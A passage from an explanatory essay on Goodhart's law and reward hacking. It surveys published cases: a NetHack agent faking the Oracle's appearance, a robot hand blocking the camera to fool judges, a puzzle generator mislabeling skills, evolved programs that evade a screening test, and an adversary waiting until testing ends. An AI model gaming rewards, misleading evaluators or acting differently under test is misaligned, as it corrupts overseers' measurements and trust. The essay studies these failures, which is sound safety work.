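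The predictor's high confidence in these sequences may have been justified, because a long run of alanine tends to form a simple helix. But a helix is no use to a designer who wants a different shape, and pLDDT does not measure whether the predicted shape matches the target. That is part of the reason optimisation produced high-confidence sequences that were poor designs. The omission matters less in ordinary designs, because their sequences come from a program that starts from the target shape.

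Kshirsagar and colleagues responded by giving the language model written warnings when more than 5 percent of the six-amino-acid stretches in a sequence were repeats, or when the length was wrong. They did not change the reward itself. With constraints, optimising for pLDDT raised it by about 18 percent, compared with 57 percent when the language model could generate anything. Much of that difference presumably came from shortcuts.

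They also added measures of how well the predicted shape matches the target, and they rescored the final designs with Chai-1, an independent predictor that had played no part in the search. A design succeeded if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on both pLDDT and TM-score, a measure of overall similarity to the target shape. About 400 proteins gave these success rates:

| Designs | RosettaFold3 | Chai-1 |
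|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Optimised for pLDDT alone | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Optimised for pLDDT and TM-score | 17.1% | 6.7% |
| Optimised for these and the distance between matching atoms | 20.5% | 5.3% |

Kshirsagar and colleagues conclude that the gains are robust, and the success rate of designs optimised for pLDDT and TM-score slightly more than doubled under both predictors. But in the other two rows, the improvement was clearly smaller under Chai-1. The objective that did best under RosettaFold3 was also not the best under Chai-1, though the gap between 5.3 and 6.7 percent is only five or six proteins.

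Agreement between two predictors still does not prove that a protein folds correctly. The same study scored the natural sequences of the target proteins, which are known to fold into the target shapes, and only 7.0 percent of them succeeded under RosettaFold3 and 2.4 percent under Chai-1. Kshirsagar and colleagues had deliberately chosen proteins with low scores, and they ran RosettaFold3 without the related natural sequences that usually help such predictors. Even so, the criterion can reject good designs as well as accept bad ones. All the checks in the study were computational, and finding out which of the optimised designs fold correctly would require making them in a laboratory.

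## Raising the indicator without the result: the causal variant

Unlike the extremal variant, which depends on unusual candidates, the causal variant can make a proxy fail on ordinary ones, because the failure depends on how the high score came about. The proxy may track the objective well while people only observe it, but stop tracking it once someone acts on the proxy directly.

### Observing a high score and forcing one

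A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Three simple diagrams cover most of the cases in this section:

| Diagram | Example | Raising the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| objective ← shared cause → proxy | Informative answers tend to be both better and longer | Pad the answer |
| objective → proxy | A tidy room has little visible clutter | Hide things under the table |
| objective → intermediate step → proxy | Learning leads to correct exam answers, which lead to good grades | Copy the answers, or alter the grades |

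In each row, the proxy and the objective are correlated, but the proxy has no causal effect on the objective. An observer can infer the usual cause from a high proxy value, but this inference fails when something else, such as padding, raised the value.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal variant with answer length. Someone who picks the longer of two honestly written answers will tend to get the more informative one, but a model that learns to write longer answers can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this variant to look much like the regressional one in their experiments, so a reader could not distinguish the two using their curves.

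Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on the shared cause, on the intermediate step and on the metric itself. Intervening on the shared cause can do some good. For example, teaching general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two different tests. But pupils then differ less in the skills that made their scores on the two tests correlate, so a score on one predicts the score on the other less well, and further training of this kind may achieve little. Intervening on the metric itself, for instance by altering grades, does not improve learning.

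This variant can occur without noise or a mistaken model. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses accurate wind measurements to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one place changes the wind.

### A learner that presses the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tested whether standard learning algorithms confuse observing an indicator with forcing it. In the test, a dog has to decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. Air pressure is high or low with equal probability in each period, and the dog can't see it. High pressure brings sun in the next period 90 percent of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often. A barometer in the house matches the pressure 90 percent of the time, but it has a button that sets the next reading to high.

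The agent earns 8 points for walking without a coat in the sun and 4 for walking with a coat in the rain. It loses 8 points for wearing the wrong thing and 1 for each period it spends waiting or pressing the button.

After an honest high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, the reading is high but the chance of sun is only 50 percent, and leaving without a coat earns nothing on average. The best strategy is to wait for an honest high reading, which takes one period of waiting on average and so earns about 4.12. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low, and then leaves without a coat, earns half of 5.12 minus half of 1, or 2.06.

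Ashton trained two algorithms ten times each. DQN, an *off-policy* method, can learn about the best policy from experience that other policies produced, including its own earlier ones. It stores past experience and trains on random samples of it. A2C, an *on-policy* method, learns only from what its current policy does. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05 on average, while A2C learned to wait in all ten and earned 4.15.

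DQN found the best strategy every time when Ashton let it observe the pressure, so the algorithm was not simply too weak for the problem. In a second experiment, where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN again pressed the button in all ten runs.

The likely cause is that the algorithms' input included the current reading and weather but not whether the dog had just pressed the button. Ashton suggests that DQN's memory therefore mixed the good walks that followed unforced high readings with the disappointing walks that followed forced ones. DQN also values an action largely by its estimate of how good the next state is. Pressing always leads to a high reading and waiting does so only half the time, so DQN rates pressing above waiting whenever it rates a high reading above a low one.

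The experiment doesn't show whether off-policy learning itself is the cause, because the two algorithms also differ in how they credit actions with rewards. A2C usually credits an action with the rewards from the next several steps, so a wet walk counts against the button press that led to it. Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded and says its success might be an artefact of this environment.

The dog's reward was the true objective, a comfortable walk, and the dog made the mistake. In the cases below, the designers made the indicator the reward, so an agent that raises it without achieving the true objective is not mistaken about its reward.

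### Rewards for steps towards a goal

To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Wins are too rare to train on, so researchers commonly use the game's score, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new level.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a competition that ranked programs by number of wins, then by median score. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. The organisers had good reason to think the score reflected skill, because winning games by human players average 6.98 million points. Skill produces both high scores and wins, but a high score is not a necessary step towards winning, since some experts try to win with as low a score as possible.

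At least two finalists, including the best neural entry, appear to have kept their characters on the first level, where the monsters are weaker. Dharna and colleagues describe high-scoring agents that learned to camp on early levels and kill monsters there, but only some of the entries involved learning. People wrote the top three programs by hand, and the best neural entry combined a trained fighter with hand-written rules. Hambro and colleagues instead attribute the choice to the teams, many of which pursued score at the expense of descending.

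Using the median added to the problem. A few very good games do not raise a median, so teams concentrated on protecting their weaker characters. Staying near the surface protected them, but probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. The best median was 5,300, only just above a beginner's score. The organisers suggest that a measure based on in-game achievements might better encourage progress.

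The same kind of score can also produce the opposite behaviour. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) reports that agents trained on the score hurried deeper into the dungeon before they were strong enough to survive there. They also killed their own pet in 99.4 percent of games, because killing it earns points and leaves the agent more monsters to kill for points. Agents trained instead on a reward that favoured events a language model judged to be progress killed the pet in 33.4 percent of games and still scored higher.

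In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles, each agent controls one unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could have finished off Protoss units instead let the units' shields regenerate and then damaged them again. Damage normally leads towards victory, but here the agents could keep causing it indefinitely without winning, much as the CoastRunners boat kept hitting targets that reappeared.

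Whidden trained another agent to play the game Pokémon Red and, to make it explore, rewarded it for novelty. The program compared each screen with those it had stored and gave a reward when none was similar enough. At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room. But it then stayed in a part of the first town that had animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept combining into new screens, so staying there was an easier way to earn rewards than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

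Whidden's fix was simple because the animations were easy to identify as the other source of novelty. It also depended on their changing the screen less than travel did, which may not be true in another game.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

With potential-based shaping, bonuses for intermediate steps cannot make circling worthwhile. Let R be the reward for the task itself, and let s and s′ be the states before and after a move. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this bonus to each move:

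F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the same policies are best under R + F and under R.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses as an agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), approaches zero as the run gets longer. The total bonus then approaches −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

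With γ = 1, the theorem requires that every run eventually reach a final state where rewards stop. All runs then end at the same potential, and the total bonus is again the same for every policy. On a closed loop, sₙ is the same state as s₀, so the bonuses add up to Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. Circling earns no bonus, however many times the agent goes round. (With γ below 1, the bonuses on a single loop need not cancel exactly, but the total over the whole run is still the same for every policy.)

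Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give an example in which a bicycle must move right through four positions to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last, which has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move right, a move right before the last one earns 2, while a move back still earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so the bicycle can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

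If the designer now gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move right still earns the extra 3, but a move left loses 3. Going back and forth lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. If the goal also has a potential of 9, every route from the first position to the goal collects a total bonus of 9, so a detour earns no extra bonus.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that they had rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

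A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. One of Klassen's examples is a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A reasonable estimate is then the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. If the potential equals the true value under the best policy, the agent can choose correctly by looking only one move ahead. Even a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged, though it may slow learning.

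In StarCraft, the designers could have kept a reward for winning and set the potential to the negative of the enemy's total health and shields. With γ = 1, 10 points of damage would add 10 to the agent's reward, and 10 points of shield recovery would subtract 10. For the Pokémon agent, a potential that depended only on its position on the map would have given no reward for standing beside the flowers.

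Ng and colleagues also show that this form is necessary, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Any other bonus can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment, though whether it does depends on the task.

The theorem does not help when R itself is wrong. If the CoastRunners designers had kept the game's points as R and added a potential for progress along the course, a lap of the lagoon would earn no bonus. It would still earn the points for three targets, so circling would remain the best policy. The NetHack score has the same problem when it is the whole reward, because adding a potential cannot make winning more valuable than the score makes it.

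The theorem is also about the best policy, but training can settle on a poor policy that earns less under the same reward.

### Faking the sign of success

A designer who rewards only the final goal still needs a program to detect when an agent reaches it, and the program may respond to a sign of success that can also have other causes. In a NetHack task, agents receive a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The program checks whether a character next to the agent looks like the Oracle.

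Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on this reward and a second one. To build the second, they showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which indicated better play. They then trained a reward model on its answers. Agents trained on both rewards found the Oracle in about 30 percent of games, according to the original paper, while agents trained without the second reward made no meaningful progress. Dharna and colleagues later gave the success rate as 40 percent.

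The agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters appear as other characters. Then they approached a monster and, instead of fighting it, tried to stay alive until it looked like the Oracle, at which point the program recorded a success.

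The diagram is the second one in the table, with another cause added: finding the Oracle → the Oracle's appearance ← hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone led to a shortcut when combined. But the task reward could be exploited this way even without the second reward. Agents trained on it alone did not find the trick, presumably because few survived long enough or had any reason to eat a yellow mold. The second reward seems to have given agents the skill to exploit the flaw.

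Whether the agent found the flaw also depended on the exact wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded them while keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

They also tested a fix that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often. The new condition rules out hallucination, one false cause of the Oracle's appearance, but nobody knew to add it until someone had watched the agent play.

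Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from OpenAI's work on Minecraft. Researchers trained a model to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining items on the way to better tools. In Minecraft, a player can click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the materials move into place, which makes the item appear in the inventory. The reward program counted this item as obtained, although the player hadn't crafted it and couldn't use it.

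The agent learned to collect rewards this way. But a crafting table that exists only as a picture can't be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never reached the more valuable items. The researchers think this is the main reason the agent trained from the general imitation model never got as far as a pickaxe, one of the easier tools to make.

The shortcut did not appear when they started from a model that had imitated only the first few minutes of human play. They attribute this to the model's strong existing habit of crafting basic items properly. Once an agent can use real tools to earn later rewards, it loses more reward by faking an item than it gains, so further training favours proper crafting. The NetHack agent had no incentive to give up its shortcut, because a hallucinated Oracle earned the full reward and completed the task.

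## Exploiting the evaluator: the adversarial variant

In the adversarial variant, a measure fails because another party knows how the measure works or has adapted to it. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the failure to "an agent with different goals than the regulator", where the regulator is whoever uses the measure. This agent works through the other three variants. It may add to the error in the scores, push candidates to extremes or act on the proxy directly. Because the agent gains from the failure, it is likely to find a new weakness once the regulator fixes the old one.

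### Opponents, incentives and accidents

Some agents start with a goal that differs from the regulator's. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the regulator selects on a metric M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is error. The agent, whose goal is H, acts first and favours states where H × X is high, so H and X are either both positive or both negative. When the regulator then selects states with high M, these tend to have a positive X, and therefore a positive H.

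Suppose a city scores building proposals on quality, but polished writing also raises the score. A contractor can polish the most profitable proposals and leave the others rough. The city will then tend to choose the profitable ones, even though the contractor's profit isn't part of the score.

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives a real example from electricity markets, where a program sets prices by solving an optimisation problem with known criteria. An owner of power plants can schedule maintenance to shift those prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

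In other cases, the regulator creates the conflict by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. They write the agent's new goal as its original goal plus the regulator's metric.

Several parties can also make a measure fail without any of them exploiting it, which Manheim calls accidental steering. Suppose a metric stops tracking the goal once the total push on a system exceeds 10, and three agents each push by 4 without knowing about the others. Each push would be safe alone, but together they reach 12. Telling the agents about each other might solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with people like the cobra breeders, who exploited the bounty deliberately.

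### Whether a trained agent counts

A trained agent resembles the cobra breeders. If it starts with no goal of its own, its training gives it only the metric to pursue. But the breeders knew what the authorities were paying for and why, and the agent may not.

On a narrow reading of the adversarial variant, the agent must understand the measure well enough to manipulate it deliberately. Gao and colleagues seem to have meant this in 2022 when they said their models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. They warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were.

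*Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some candidates that implement adversarial strategies. The adversary can therefore also come from the designers' own optimisation, though it won't appear until that optimisation is strong enough to find it.

The broad reading needs a limit, because every trained agent adapts to its reward. One reasonable limit is to count only behaviour that misleads the evaluator about what happened. The CoastRunners boat would not qualify, because it hit real targets and the game counted them correctly. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle would qualify, though its shortcut also fits the causal variant.

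### A robot hand and a human judge

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method for training agents without a hand-written reward. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and selects more clips for the person to compare where it is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

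In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of it, which made the hand appear to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the people judging the clips saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not easily tell how far the hand was from the object.

The robot did not need to know that anyone was watching. At some point the hand probably blocked the view by chance, and a judge mistook this for progress. The reward function would then have scored similar positions higher, and training would have made them more common.

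On the narrow reading, the judges made an honest mistake. But new human judgements can correct the errors a reward model makes when it is pushed too far from its training data, as Gao and colleagues assume in their calculation about retraining. Here the algorithm kept collecting human judgements as the robot improved, and they didn't help as long as the judges saw the same misleading picture.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. The judges and the learning algorithm stayed the same, but the judges could now tell a real grasp from a fake one. This kind of repair works only if someone can make the difference visible. The lines would not show, for example, whether a grip was firm enough to survive a knock.

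### Language models as judges

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a system that builds a varied collection of hard Python puzzles. One language model, the generator, writes puzzles meant to require a particular combination of skills, such as recursion and geometry. Another, the labeller, judges which of 20 skills each finished puzzle requires. The system files the puzzle under the labeller's combination and later shows the generator some of the stored puzzles as examples.

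In preliminary experiments by Dharna and colleagues, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, whether or not the code used them. The labeller accepted these descriptions, so most categories filled up and the collection looked varied when it was not.

No one was training the generator, so the pressure came from the choice of examples it saw. A simple puzzle with a false label counted as a rare combination of skills, and the system showed the generator rare combinations more often. The generator then imitated the misleading descriptions. It may have first listed the skills only because its instructions mentioned them, not to deceive the labeller.

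Pourcel and colleagues responded by withholding the generator's own description from the labeller. In the published system, a model describes each finished puzzle without being told which skills the generator was asked to target, and the labeller uses that description along with the code. They say this reduces the problem but warn that any feedback from an AI model can be exploited in this way.

Pourcel and colleagues consider their measure of difficulty safer because it depends on running code. A language model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and the score is the percentage of attempts that fail. The system discards puzzles the model never solves. The researchers point out a weakness in this measure, though they never saw it exploited. A puzzle could accept answers at random, one time in 50, regardless of what they are. The model would then have a 64 percent chance of at least one success,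 which would keep the puzzle from being discarded. With exactly one success, the puzzle would score 98 out of 100 for difficulty.

Rainbow Teaming, a project that searches automatically for weaknesses in language models' safety training, ran into a similar problem. The search generated varied prompts and kept those that seemed to draw unsafe responses from a target model, scoring each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search began to find prompts that also confused the classifier. The classifier marked safe responses as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that didn't draw unsafe responses.

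Samvelyan attributes the failure to prompts unlike anything the classifier had been trained on, so it is also a case of the extremal variant. The search was designed to find inputs that fool one model, but inputs that fooled the classifier also raised the score, and nothing steered the search away from them.

The team replaced the scores with a judge that compares candidates, and Samvelyan says this proved more resilient, possibly because a single inflated score can keep a bad candidate at the top indefinitely, whereas comparisons make it compete with each new rival. But a judge that compares candidates can still be fooled, since the people who judged the robot hand were also comparing clips.

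### A level generator that favoured one player

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to train agents on environments that another program generates. If the generator's reward is simply the agent's failure, it can build mazes with no route to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. Their method, PAIRED, therefore adds a second agent. The *protagonist* is the agent they want to train, and the *antagonist* is on the generator's side. Both agents play the same level, and the generator's reward is the difference between their scores:

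gap = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

An impossible maze gives both agents no reward, so the gap between their rewards is zero. The generator earns a reward only by building levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. The antagonist is also rewarded for a large gap, and the protagonist for a small one.

On a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a purely adversarial generator.

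Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED failed in a robotics task where the generator applied forces to the agents while they moved. The generator appeared to tell the agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never established how it did this. The agents may have begun to move differently, which would have let the generator identify them by their positions.

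The gap between the agents' scores is a useful measure only if both face the same conditions. Suppose the antagonist scores 80 on a level and the protagonist scores 60. The gap of 20 suggests that the protagonist has something to learn, and it could close the gap by copying the antagonist. If the generator helps the antagonist and hinders the protagonist, the scores might be 95 and 5, and copying the antagonist would no longer close the gap of 90. In the mazes, the generator could not treat the agents differently because it finished each level before either agent entered.

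Dennis and colleagues had reported good results on a similar task, in which the generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The failure is therefore not inevitable whenever a generator can act during play, though it is unclear why the outcomes differed.

PAIRED fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition better than the robot hand does, because it contains separate learners with conflicting rewards. The designers meant the generator and antagonist to work against the protagonist, but not to defeat the comparison that was supposed to keep the levels fair.

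### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

The clearest evidence on whether exploiting an evaluator requires intent comes from much simpler programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that Charles Ofria ran for research published by Wilke and colleagues in 2001. The "organisms" were small programs that copied themselves, with occasional mutations. An organism could run its code faster, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain tasks.

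Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of rising copying rates. So he paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted the mutant.

Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

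Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

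The test deleted mutants that replicated quickly everywhere and spared those that replicated quickly only outside it. The spared mutants then outreproduced the rest of the population, so the test itself selected for organisms that could evade it. Mutation and selection are enough to explain this behaviour without any organism representing the test or Ofria, although Dharna and colleagues write of the organisms' "understanding of the test". Lehman and colleagues say that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality.

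The broad reading, which does not require an adversary to have intent, is more useful in practice. For someone deciding whether to trust a test result, the organisms' continuing adaptation matters more than whether anything intended it. One could object that the test was just badly designed. It was badly designed, but an ordinary flaw would not have produced a new evasion after the repair. The broad reading also means that an evaluator can't be assumed safe just because the agents it judges are weak, since these organisms were far simpler than the models Gao and colleagues studied.

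Intent still matters for predicting when an exploit will appear. The organisms could adapt to the test because it had screened their ancestors many times, so a single test with unfamiliar inputs would probably have given an accurate result. An agent that can reason about its situation may recognise a test it has never met. In 2024, for example, Claude 3 Opus remarked that an out-of-place sentence about pizza might be there to check whether it was paying attention. It still answered the question correctly, and whether a model can recognise a test is a separate question from what it is pursuing. But *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating anything. If it does wait, even a new and secret test could be falsely reassuring.

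## Simulator bugs and unstated constraints

In most of the cases so far, the fault lay in the score or in whoever assigned it. Other agents earn a sensible reward in an unwanted way because their environment allows something the designers did not expect. The Doom agent that extinguished fireballs did this inside a learned model, and agents also do it in hand-written simulators and physical machines. Goodhart's law is about measures, so it does not obviously apply when the reward seems right and the problem is in the environment.

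### A flawed measure or a flawed environment

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well within the rules of the task without achieving the underlying goal, as the CoastRunners boat did. In the second, the environment is flawed, and a glitch or missing rule lets the agent bypass the challenge even if the reward is reasonable. Designers usually address the first kind by changing the reward and the second by fixing the bug or enforcing the rule.

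The boundary between a flawed environment and a flawed reward is blurred because the two specify the task together. Suppose a robot can earn 3 points by working inside a room and 5 by leaving it, and the designers want it to stay. They can build a wall to prevent it from leaving, or deduct 10 points for leaving, which makes leaving worth −5. Either change makes staying the best policy, so the same failure looks like a flawed environment or a flawed reward depending on the repair. The repairs can fail in different ways, since the wall has to hold and the penalty works only if every exit is detected.

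Some early experiments with the StarCraft battles used no shaping reward, so the agents could not gain reward by letting enemy shields regenerate. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards rose and the team thought training was going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The fairly competent computer player built into StarCraft II then took control and fought the battle for them.

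The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designers had penalised the agents for triggering the takeover, the case would have belonged under flawed rewards.

The researchers wanted agents that could control an army, and they used victories as evidence of that ability. The reward looks right only if winning battles was itself the true objective. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, a battle won by the agents and a battle won by the built-in player have the same metric value M but very different goal values G. A reward that is right for every outcome the designers imagined can still be a proxy once an agent finds one they did not, so Goodhart's law can also apply when the flaw is in the environment.

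### Hide-and-seek in a physics engine

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The agents got no reward for using the boxes and ramps in the play area, but competition made these objects useful.

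After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy.

By 380 million games, however, the seekers had learned to surf. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the environment allows this even when they aren't touching the ground, whereas a real person on a box would need something else to push against. Gripping an object ties it to the agent, so when a seeker stood on a box, gripped it and pushed itself along, the box moved too.

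In early versions, the floor had no edge. Hiders, who start with time to prepare, could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. Dharna and colleagues say that the hiders therefore always won, but the technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, says that hiders rarely learned to do this. The designers added walls around the play area and a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square.

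Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at a certain angle until the ramps went through the wall. This worked because MuJoCo, the physics engine, only approximates contact between solid objects, and the approximation failed in that position. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. OpenAI commented in 2019 that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

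Baker and colleagues list surfing as one of six stages of emerging strategy and also as one of the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Surfing successfully demonstrated that competition produces new strategies, but it failed to demonstrate tool use that would work in the real world.

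*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats the game with one hider and one seeker, both using a pretrained model. They see only computer-generated images of the scene, act by writing short Python programs and keep notes between rounds of five games. The hiders built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). *AgentGarten* cautions against a direct comparison with the earlier agents, which started with no knowledge of objects or tools. But if pretrained agents find bugs as quickly as they find uses for ramps, designers will have much less time to notice a problem.

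### A humanoid that slid on its hips

In a standard robotics task, a simulated humanoid learns to move forward as fast as possible, and the run ends if its torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the penalties for thrashing on the ground after a fall would otherwise count against the good steps before it. The height limit also enforces an unstated rule that walking means staying upright.

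Batra and colleagues removed the limit while using an algorithm that collects many different ways of moving and sorts them by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground. The researchers had assumed that a proportion of zero was impossible, but the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet spent almost no time on the ground.

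Dharna and colleagues describe the hip-sliding robot as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but nothing in their account of its movement seems to break the simulated physics. The robot violated only an assumption about what counts as walking, and the researchers had wanted variety. Krakovna and colleagues describe better evidence of a bug, a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They blame the designer's incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics.

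Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a failure of abstraction, not the bug itself. The designers' picture of the task leaves out something the agent can use. The same could happen outside a simulator if, for example, the designers of a traffic system assumed its software had no security flaws.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. An evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of programmable switches, and a computer tested each circuit in hardware. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second.

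The score for any circuit above 60 cycles per second was:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f is the average frequency over 20 samples. The last factor is largest when f equals the target, and f_min / f_max is 1 when the lowest and highest sampled frequencies are the same. Layzell included a to reward strong output even if it was just noise, because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance and evolution had nothing to build on when the score rewarded only oscillation.

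Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The 20 samples used for scoring covered only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score.

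The fault lay in the assumption that the circuit itself would generate the signal, since the physical world has no bugs. Here too, Layzell could have changed either the measure, by sampling for longer, or the environment, by shielding the circuits from radio waves.

Some circuits also depended on the laboratory in ways that a longer sample would not have detected. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. In a typical oscillator, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent.

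Bird and Layzell nevertheless welcomed the radio. They argue that it was only the second device to develop a new kind of sensor without a designer specifying what it should detect. They add that a simulation could not have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals a simulated circuit can receive. The physical circuit could receive signals that nobody had planned for, which let evolution bypass the task but also made the new sensor possible.

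### A fusion controller that strained the machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator and then let it control the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland, with no further tuning. They recommend a "minimally specified" reward, which gives the algorithm as much freedom as possible in how it reaches the goal.

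They also knew the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions. Instead of correcting it, they used rewards and rules for ending a run to keep the controller away from those conditions. Similar rules enforced known operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

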